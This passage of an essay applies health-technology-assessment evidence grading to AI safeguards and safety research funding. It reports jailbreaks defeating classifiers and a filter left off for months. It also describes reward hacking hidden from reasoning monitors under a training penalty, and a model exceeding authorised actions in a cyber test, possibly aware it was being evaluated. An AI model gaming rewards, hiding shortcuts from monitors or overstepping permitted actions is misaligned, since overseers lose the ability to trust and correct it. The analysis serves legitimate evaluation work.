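Suppose, with invented numbers, that there would be 1,000 incidents without the filter. If 80% of the attackers use a model that has the filter, it blocks 95% of those, and 40% of the people it blocks give up, the filter prevents 304 incidents. Testing measures only the 95%. Blocking 99% instead would prevent another 13 incidents, but if only 10% of blocked attackers gave up, the total would fall to 76, below the 200 the filter has to prevent to be worth its $20 million.

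The share of requests blocked is a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters. Surrogates have misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial of two of the drugs in patients whose irregular beats had already responded to treatment. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

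NICE therefore looks for evidence that a surrogate predicts the real outcome. The best evidence comes from trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome. A consistent association between the two is weaker evidence, and a plausible explanation of why they would be linked is weaker still. Most AI safeguards are supported only by a plausible explanation. Someone who can't get help from a chatbot is presumably less likely to succeed in building a weapon, but nobody knows how much less.

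Reviewers often use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers mark the evidence down for problems such as biased methods, inconsistent results or wide margins of error. They also mark it down for indirectness, where the study's patients, treatment or outcomes differ from the ones the decision is about. For AI safeguards, indirectness is usually the biggest problem.

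### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

The foundation's filter is a classifier, an AI model that reads a conversation and stops it if the content looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a similar system at Anthropic. The researchers ran 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts against the same chatbot with and without the classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without them and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

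The protection required 23.7% more computing, and the chatbot refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reduced both the computing and the refusals in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system needs a fortieth of the computing of a simpler baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

Even if a classifier wrongly refuses only 0.05% of requests, its wrong refusals can far outnumber the dangerous requests, because dangerous requests are so rare. At 100 million requests a day, that rate produces 50,000 wrong refusals. If one request in a million is dangerous, there are only 100 to catch, so the classifier refuses about 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. A wrong refusal matters little to most users, but it could seriously hinder a vaccine researcher,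 and an assessment should count that.

A 95% block rate is also an average over attacks, but a catastrophe might need only one skilled attacker. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, 339 people took part and four got through all eight levels. One of the four found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the protection across many questions.

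Other developers' defences have done much worse against determined testers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks had succeeded. Both sets of results can be accurate, because a defence's block rate depends on whether the attackers have studied it.

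A classifier can also fail to protect in ordinary use because it isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run between May 2025 and April 2026 on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and converse with models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging, so nobody noticed for eleven months. In a separate incident, a few contractors got hold of an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers running.

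Anthropic later had another AI model search all the human messages from the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it also said the discovery was a reason to think other undiscovered problems like it were more likely.

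An HTA reviewer would consider this a rather poor natural experiment. Apparently no one attempted misuse while the filter was off, which could mean that the filter prevents very little. But by a statistical rule of thumb, if none of *n* people do something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 50,000 people, that is 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 people attempting misuse on a service with 100 million users. Contractors also aren't typical users, and the AI model that searched the messages might have missed something.

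There is some evidence that people try to use AI models for biological misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons, in a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). These case reports help with the first number in the calculation because they show that attempts happen. They can't show what the people would have achieved if they hadn't been blocked, or what they did next.

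### Removing hazardous material from training data

A user who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier, so developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models from scratch, with and without this filtering. They then tested the models with questions on biology relevant to weapons.

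The filtered models did much worse on those questions and no worse on unrelated ones. They also withstood attempts to teach them the missing material, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods withstood. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

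This is a well-controlled experiment with a large effect and a low cost. Its weakness is again the outcome, because the questions test a model's knowledge and a funder wants to know what a person could do with the model's help. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation, for example through a search tool. So the filtering may do little against a person who can find the right documents and only needs help understanding them.

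The result may not transfer to the largest models either. The models in the experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. A far more capable model might work out the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data, and experiments on small models can't show whether it would.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone building a biological weapon might need to order synthetic DNA. Many of the companies that make it screen orders by comparing them with sequences from dangerous organisms. This safeguard acts much closer to the harm than a chatbot filter does, and it works the same way whether or not the customer used AI.

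Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested four screening programs in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern into tens of thousands of variants, and found that the programs often failed to recognise them. After developers updated the software, it caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function. The team worked only on computers and didn't make the proteins, so they had to predict which variants would still work.

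The result was very different in a test with real orders. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) placed disguised orders for individually harmless pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the test with real orders covered whole companies, including their checks on customers, and used different disguises. But the 97% figure measures only the software's efficacy, and the 2 refusals out of 38 are the closest anyone has come to measuring the effectiveness of screening.

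The main cost of screening is staff time, because a trained person has to look into each flagged order, and most flagged orders come from legitimate scientists. The order test suggests that getting suppliers to use existing software and check who their customers are might do more good than improving the software. A funder who relied on the software test alone would probably pay for better software.

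### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a team can act less safely than a single agent running on the same model. Their experiment is as close to a randomised drug trial as anything in this field, because they randomly assigned how each team was organised and repeated each set-up about 30 times on each of five models.

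In the main task, agents had to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The researchers asked for a program that catches at least 95% of the sepsis cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both, because 28 of the patients have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

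The ordinary team had one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The agents in the team tended to work only on their own parts. They tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix problems they saw.

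Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the five models. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. A group chat and several kinds of peer review didn't reliably help.

Under GRADE, this evidence would start at high certainty, but a reviewer would then mark it down, partly because the results are inconsistent. The safety lead's effect ranged from a gain of 79 points on Mythos Preview to a loss of about half a point on an older model, Opus 4.1. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and the safety goal was to avoid misinformation, adding the lead produced a gain of only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, while adding both the lead and the specification produced a gain of 8.5. All five models tested come from Anthropic. The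 researchers also picked both tasks because earlier work had found teams to be less safe on them, so the average benefit on other tasks may well be smaller.

The safety score is a surrogate with an obvious weakness, because a program that treats every patient catches every case and gets a perfect score. A gain may therefore reflect more caution rather than a better program. Srinivasan and colleagues think the safety specification works by making the program more cautious. Raising the share of the 28 sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points means treating about seven more patients. This costs an extra $3,500 for each additional case caught if the program adds no false alarms, and more if it does. That would be good value for real patients, but these records were synthetic.

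### Google's training penalty

In October 2026 Google described a case in which a surrogate improved while the thing it stood for got worse. Developers train models partly by scoring their work on set tasks, and models sometimes learn to get a high score by a shortcut, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer and often mention the shortcut there, so people who monitor models for bad behaviour read the reasoning.

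*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model used words related to hacking 61% less often over the course of training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Someone who judged the penalty by those words would have considered it a great success.

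But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the run began with 100 hacks, it would have ended with about 126. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

Google also had a rough control. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change. The evidence is still limited because this was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, and the 26% is based on characteristics associated with hacking rather than a full count of hacks.

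The heart drugs and the penalty failed in a similar way, by suppressing a warning sign and so making it unreliable. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which had been a good sign of danger, and the penalty discouraged words in the model's reasoning that had been a good sign of shortcuts. Google cites the penalty result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Other developers may have the same problem. In a heading in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as having exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

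A monitor that read the reasoning perfectly but saw nothing else would have caught 89% of the hacks at the start of the run and 64% at the end. A funder who tested it only at the start would have overestimated what share of hacks it caught at the end, even though the monitor hadn't changed.

### Grading the safeguards

The table gives illustrative grades on GRADE's scale. The first grade is for the result the researchers measured, and the second is for the claim that the safeguard prevents serious harm.

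| Safeguard | Measured result | Prevents harm | Main reason for the lower grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers | Moderate | Very low | Attackers may adapt, or use a model without them |
| Filtered training data | Moderate | Very low | Small models, and a test of knowledge rather than of use |
| DNA order screening | Moderate | Low | Most suppliers filled disguised orders |
| Safety lead in agent teams | Moderate | Very low | Effect varies widely by model and task |

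Another reviewer could reasonably move any of these grades by one level. DNA screening gets a slightly better second grade because it acts on a physical step that is hard to avoid, so linking its test results to reduced harm takes fewer assumptions. No study of the four safeguards measured whether real-world harm fell.

In GRADE, a very low rating means that the true effect is probably quite different from the estimate. The effect could be larger, so the rating doesn't show that a safeguard fails. A classifier might stop someone who would have killed millions of people, and no test would record that.

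### Why the evidence expires

Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) advised NICE in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* that even good evidence about advanced AI products used in health care loses its relevance when the products change, which they call evidence decay. A 1990 trial of aspirin is still informative because aspirin hasn't changed, but a hospital's AI assistant can change through updates to its model, instructions or data, sometimes without a new version number. The researchers also warn that technical accuracy is an unreliable guide to real-world impact.

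Their remedy is to tie each recommendation to a specific version, configuration and use of the product, and to say in advance which changes should trigger a new review. A funder could write the same terms into a grant. For a classifier, the triggers might be a new underlying model, a newly published attack method, or a new way for users to reach the model. Anthropic's feedback platforms would have counted as a new way to reach the model.

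How long a safeguard keeps working can change whether it is worth funding. Suppose the foundation's filter must prevent 200 incidents to justify its cost. At a steady 100 incidents a year, it would prevent 300 over three years, but only 100 if attackers learned to defeat it after the first year.

Tests, like safeguards, go out of date. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find the upper limit of what the model could do. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, METR (2026) reported that the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in its earlier tests, and concluded that it would need harder tasks to find the limit.

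More capable models may also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The model had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have been aware of the evaluation. If they were aware, the improvement could disappear in ordinary use.

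### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Three METR researchers examined that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

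The three reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was relatively light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

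A year in which AI models caused no catastrophe is weak evidence that safeguards work, because the baseline risk, meaning the risk without safeguards, was probably low. Similarly, if few patients in a drug trial would have fallen ill without treatment, their good health is little evidence that the drug works. A safeguard's benefit is the baseline risk multiplied by the fraction of that risk it removes, and both can change as models improve.

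Tests on present models can't show whether a safeguard will work as well on more capable ones. Suppose a safeguard halves a risk of 10 basis points (0.1%), preventing 5. If more capable models raise the risk to 200 basis points and the safeguard still halves it, it prevents 100 and is twenty times as valuable. But if the new models can get around the safeguard and it removes only 2% of the risk, it prevents 4 basis points and leaves 196.

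The baseline may already be rising. In November, with much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR reviewed a different part of the same report, on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

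### Whether weak measurements are better than none

A supporter of near-term safeguards could reply that this standard is impossible to meet. Nobody can run a trial that waits for engineered pandemics, and health regulators don't require such trials in comparable cases. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018 based on animal studies and safety tests in people, because no one has smallpox any more. That was probably sensible, even though in later trials in people with mpox, a related disease, the drug healed sores no faster than a placebo.

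The reply is mostly right. Weak tests are fairly good at exposing safeguards that don't work, even if they can't show how much good the others do. Srinivasan and colleagues found that having AI agents review each other's work is unreliable, and without that result a funder might have paid for it because it sounds sensible. The disguised DNA orders revealed a problem that suppliers could then fix. A funder of research whose effects haven't been measured doesn't have even this way of discarding bad options.

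But measurement does more harm than good when people start to train models to score well on the measure, or to pay for better scores. Google's engineers would have been better off with no count of hacking-related words than with one they trusted, because the count moved in the wrong direction. Cotra (2026) also worries, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that AI companies report. Funders can reduce this danger by paying for tests that developers don't see in advance and by checking a second measure that nobody is trying to improve.

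A funder should also include the uncertainty in the calculation rather than treat the test result as the benefit. If between 10% and 40% of blocked attackers give up, the foundation's filter prevents between 76 and 304 incidents. After subtracting the 200 incidents that its $20 million has to prevent, the net benefit is between −124 and 104 incidents, even though the block rate is 95% in every case.

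## Estimating the payoff of speculative research

The foundation has a measurement of the share of dangerous requests its filter blocks, but nothing comparable for the mathematicians. Health economists often face a similar gap. A cancer trial might last two years, while the drug's cost per QALY depends on how many patients are alive after ten. Analysts need that number, so they estimate it and try to show how wrong the estimate could be.

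### Simulating the uncertainty

Health economists use probabilistic sensitivity analysis to calculate the probability that a drug is worth its price. An analyst replaces each uncertain number in the model with a probability distribution, which gives the chance of every possible value. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this many times. The share of results above zero is that probability. *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis* (Adalsteinsson and Toumi, 2013) reports that NICE has required this analysis since 2004.

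A typical example is *Cost-effectiveness of ramucirumab plus paclitaxel as maintenance therapy* (2026), which assesses a treatment for stomach cancer. The researchers ran 1,000 simulation rounds, drawing costs from gamma distributions, which never go below zero but allow occasional very high values. They drew probabilities and quality-of-life weights from beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1.

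Redrawing the numbers can't reveal a mistake in the model's structure. If an analyst assumes that a drug keeps working after patients stop taking it, but the benefit fades, all 1,000 results will be wrong in the same direction. Analysts usually check for this by building the model in more than one way and comparing the results. *Methods of international health technology assessment agencies for economic evaluations* (2013) lists nine agencies that address this structural uncertainty, eight of which recommend testing it with sensitivity or scenario analyses.

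### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When analysts have no data, they ask experts, as is routine in health care. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which 23 of 25 company submissions to NICE used expert judgement. The paper also sets out a structured way to collect such judgement, called expert elicitation.

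They recommend choosing at least five experts for their knowledge of the subject and their range of views, and recording any conflicts of interest. The analyst trains the experts to express uncertainty and tests the questions on a few people first. Each question should be about something an expert could observe, such as how many of 100 patients will be alive after five years, rather than an abstract statistic.

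Each expert then answers alone. In one common format, the expert places chips in bins along a scale, and putting 5 of 20 chips in a bin means the expert sees a 25% chance that it contains the true value. The experts see their answers as a graph, can revise them, and explain their reasoning. Finally, the analyst fits a distribution to each expert's answers and averages the distributions, giving every expert equal weight.

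Bojke and colleagues admit that almost all of these choices have little evidence behind them. Equal weighting, for instance, can let one expert dominate the average when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose five experts put the mathematicians' chance of success at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The average is about 1.2%, twelve times the middle estimate, and about 80% of it comes from the most optimistic expert. In the first example, the research was the better buy if its chance of success was above 0.3%. The average is well above that threshold, although three of the five experts put the chance below it.

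One alternative is to give more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the researchers already know or will soon learn. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes this method. Each expert gives ranges for the unknown quantities and for related calibration questions. If the ranges are meant to contain the truth 90% of the time, about one answer in ten should fall outside them. An expert who misses six in ten is badly overconfident and gets a low weight.

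Many experts do badly on this test. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Combining the experts' answers well can partly make up for this. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 calibration questions. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weight and taking the median improved forecasts by 46% over pooling their single best guesses. Weighting the experts by their scores raised the improvement to 65%.

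Health agencies rarely use structured expert elicitation. Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025), in *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, reviewed 35 recent NICE cancer appraisals and found that only four had used it to estimate long-term survival. None of the four included a public explanation of how the company chose its experts. They concluded that current methods and reporting are "not fit for purpose".

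An AI safety funder could still borrow the better parts. It could ask experts how long a newly published defence will last before someone breaks it, or whether a given group will prove a stated theorem within a year, and score the answers. But no one can write calibration questions about past cases of transformative AI, because there aren't any. Predicting next year's results well is only weak evidence that an expert can judge whether a theory will protect people from systems that don't exist yet. Adding more experts may not help much either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single best guesses are occasionally wrong by enormous amounts, and that averages of such guesses may never converge.

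### A chain of four probabilities

Nobody has the experience to answer the question "How much will this grant reduce the risk of catastrophe?" Smaller questions are easier to think about, and elicitation guidelines agree on breaking large ones down. For a research programme, one natural breakdown is:

**reduction in risk = chance the problem is real × chance the research succeeds in time × chance developers adopt the result × chance nobody would have found it anyway**

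The problem is real if AI would cause a catastrophe without a result like this one. The formula also assumes that the result, if developers adopt it, removes the danger completely. The table applies the formula to the mathematicians' $20 million grant.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The problem is real | 1% | 10% | 35% |
| The research succeeds in time | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
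| Developers adopt the result | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody would have found it anyway | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| **Reduction in risk (basis points)** | **0.0001** | **0.1** | **17** |

People who work on AI risk hold views across most of the range in the first row. Jones puts the risk at 1% in the main case, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35% (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*). The other rows are invented, but none of the ranges looks absurd. Together they produce a high estimate 168,000 times the low one. The grant costs $1.2 million per basis point in the high case, below Sempere's lowest threshold, and $200 billion in the low case, far above his ceiling.

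The four numbers are unlikely to all be at the bottom of their ranges, or all at the top, and a simulation can account for this. If a computer draws each probability independently, with every doubling within the range equally likely, 90% of the results lie between about 0.002 and 0.9 basis points, which is still a spread of several hundredfold. The median is 0.04 basis points and the average is 0.2. More than half of that average comes from the highest tenth of the results, so a funder who relies on it is mostly betting on a few favorable combinations of probabilities.

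The draws probably shouldn't be independent, though. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, the mathematicians have a 0.19% chance of success, but there is only a 5% chance that nobody else would have found the answer. If it is hard, they have a 0.01% chance of success, and there is a 35% chance that nobody else would have found the answer. The averages are 0.1% and 20%, the same as in the table's middle column. But because the grant is less likely to succeed when its success would matter more, the correct product is only about a third of the one in the table. Bojke and colleagues deal with this problem by asking about linked quantities conditionally. Here, an expert would estimate the chance of success assuming that alignment is hard.

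The chain may also be wrong to treat alignment as a puzzle that someone either solves or doesn't. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that no single approach will guarantee alignment. If he is right, safety may come from many partial improvements. Suppose the whole field spends $4 billion before transformative AI arrives and lowers the risk by 100 basis points. A $20 million grant with the field's average effect per dollar would lower it by 0.5 basis points. That is five times the chain's middle estimate, and an HTA analyst would report both figures.

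### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, avoided most of the chain by commissioning models that measure a programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of reduced risk. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

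A year of a professor's work counts as much as ten years of a scientist's, and a year of a PhD student's work counts a tenth as much as a scientist's. Research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Work done a year later counts 20% less, partly because early researchers have more influence on a young field.

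*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* introduces the method with a simple invented programme. It spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work on adversarial robustness for 58 years instead of on something irrelevant to safety. That gives

**10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs**

or 58 per million dollars. This simple version leaves out discounting. At the Center's rate of 20% a year, the 11.6 would shrink to about 0.6, since most of the work lies decades away.

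The full model includes discounting, changes in productivity and the chance that people leave the field. The table gives its results for four student programmes and two options for paying researchers directly.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-day fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
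| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The model values one year of one scientist's work at 84 QARYs. It assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and counts work on trojans tenfold, which together multiply the year by 100 before any discount. The analysis describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses", and some of them change the ranking. For example, the student group comes first if the discount rate is very high and joint last if it is very low.

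A more basic objection is that QARYs measure how much research is done rather than how much safer it makes AI. A QALY measures something patients want for its own sake, while a QARY is more like an hour of a surgeon's time, which is an input to care. A year of research on a method that no developer adopts can still count in full. The relevance weight reflects an opinion about what will make AI safer, but that opinion comes from one organisation, whereas QALY weights usually come from surveys.

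The Center replies that estimating basis points directly would need much stronger assumptions, and that it is easier to find out how many researchers a programme reaches and what they work on. This is a fair defence when a funder is choosing between two training programmes, because the estimates for both leave out the same later steps. It doesn't help the foundation, whose filter would produce no research and so would score zero QARYs, however many attacks it prevented.

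### Why the best-looking proposal is probably overrated

The Center also modelled programmes for professional researchers. A social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, scored highest by far. It would cost $5,200 and produce 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per million dollars, making it about 170 times as cost-effective as hiring the talented scientist. The estimate depends on the event very slightly changing what guests study over many years, an effect nobody had measured. The Center noted that such events would be hard to scale up, and didn't conclude that funders should spend mainly on them.

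When a funder compares many noisy estimates, the highest is probably too high, even if the people who made it were careful and unbiased. It is likely to reflect an upward error as well as real merit. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten research proposals would each reduce risk by exactly 0.1 basis points, and the estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The highest of the ten will usually be around 3.5 basis points, which is 35 times too high.

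The standard correction is to pull each estimate towards a prior, which is what the funder would have expected of such a proposal before seeing the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the further it should move. When errors are this large, it makes sense to measure everything in orders of magnitude:

**corrected estimate = prior + weight × (estimate − prior)**

**weight = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)**

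The spread is how much the true value of such proposals varies, and the error is how far off the estimate typically is.

Suppose a typical proposal reduces risk by 0.1 basis points, with a spread of half an order of magnitude, or about threefold. A research proposal has an estimated reduction of 10 basis points and a typical error of one order of magnitude, so its estimate gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The estimate is two orders of magnitude above the prior, so the corrected value is 0.4 orders above it, or 0.25 basis points. A tested safeguard has an estimated reduction of only 1 basis point, but its typical error is 0.3 orders, or about twofold. Its estimate gets a weight of 0.74, and the corrected value is 0.54 basis points.

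| Proposal | Original estimate | Corrected, narrow spread | Corrected, wide spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 10 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Tested safeguard | 1 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The safeguard comes out ahead after the correction, although its original estimate was a tenth of the research's. But in the last column, where the true value of proposals varies by a full order of magnitude instead of half of one, the correction lowers the research's high estimate by less, and the research comes out slightly ahead.

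Some researchers think the spread is very wide. The AI researcher leogao has written that the impact of research is extremely long-tailed, and that most well-executed research is useless because it goes in the wrong direction. If so, a funder should discount surprisingly high estimates less, but expect most of the projects it backs to achieve nothing. It should base both the prior and the spread on a record of how earlier speculative projects turned out.

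### Was ambitious interpretability worth it?

Drug developers have such a record. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved, and the rate is known for many kinds of disease. AI safety has no comparable record. In 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun planned to list ambitious safety projects that hadn't worked out, to thank the people who had tried them. He gave up because he felt uncomfortable including or leaving out anyone's work without a more thorough analysis.

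The discussion under his post turned into a dispute about mechanistic interpretability, the field's largest bet of this kind. This research tries to work out how the calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Its ambitious version aims to understand networks completely, so that people could check what a model is really doing. According to Wiblin, interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, but Nanda told him that its most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since switched to problems where it can measure progress on today's models, and it explains the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

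One commenter on Braun's post thought interpretability was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what its researchers could have done instead, and that interpretability's air of ambition had made the research worse. Braun disagreed, and listed some interpretability among the ambitious work he thinks is or was worth doing. He also thought jobs and funding discourage ambition. A commenter from Coefficient Giving replied that the organization had made around $40 million in grants over the previous year to people using mathematical methods to pursue stronger assurances of safety.

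AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further than the thread. It argues that companies and institutes have put talent and millions of dollars into mechanistic interpretability for a decade and a half, and that no finding has held up over time.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for continuing the research because future AI will probably look very different from current models, and a safety method is more likely to keep working if people understand why it works. The essay also points to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a model. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it has to train special models to do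 so, and every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests the field has devised.

The critics are right that opportunity cost is the proper test, but nobody has estimated it. The field gave up little if most of those hundreds of people would otherwise have worked on AI products, but it may have given up a lot if they would have worked on AI control or on better tests of safeguards. The disappointing results also don't show that the bet was bad when people made it, because even a good bet may have only a 10% chance of success.

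A funder learns almost nothing about the odds from one failure. Suppose one person thinks ambitious research programmes succeed 10% of the time and another thinks 1%, so they expect any given programme to fail with 90% and 99% probability. It would take about 30 failures in a row to make the first view look clearly wrong, because the chance of that run is 4% if the first person is right and 74% if the second is. AI safety hasn't had 30 programmes on the scale of interpretability, and it probably won't before funders have to decide.

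### A hit rate from automated mathematics

AI has recently produced a much larger sample of attempts at theory. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*). That is a hit rate of about 9%, far above the 0.1% in the middle column of the chain.

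The two numbers measure different things. Mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, and anyone with enough skill can check a proof. In alignment, much of the work is finding a precise statement of what people mean by safe behaviour. The 9% also includes partial progress, but a safety guarantee with a missing step may be worth very little. Even a complete proof might not hold for real training, which is also a problem for Resolution.

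The release should still change the estimate, because mathematicians with access to such a model can try far more ideas. But it raises one probability in the estimate and lowers another. If AI raises the mathematicians' chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, it probably also makes it easier for someone else to find the same result. If the chance that nobody else would have found it falls from 20% to 2%, the product of the two is unchanged. The grant is then most valuable for work that AI won't soon do unprompted, such as deciding which theorems would matter.

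### When safety research does harm

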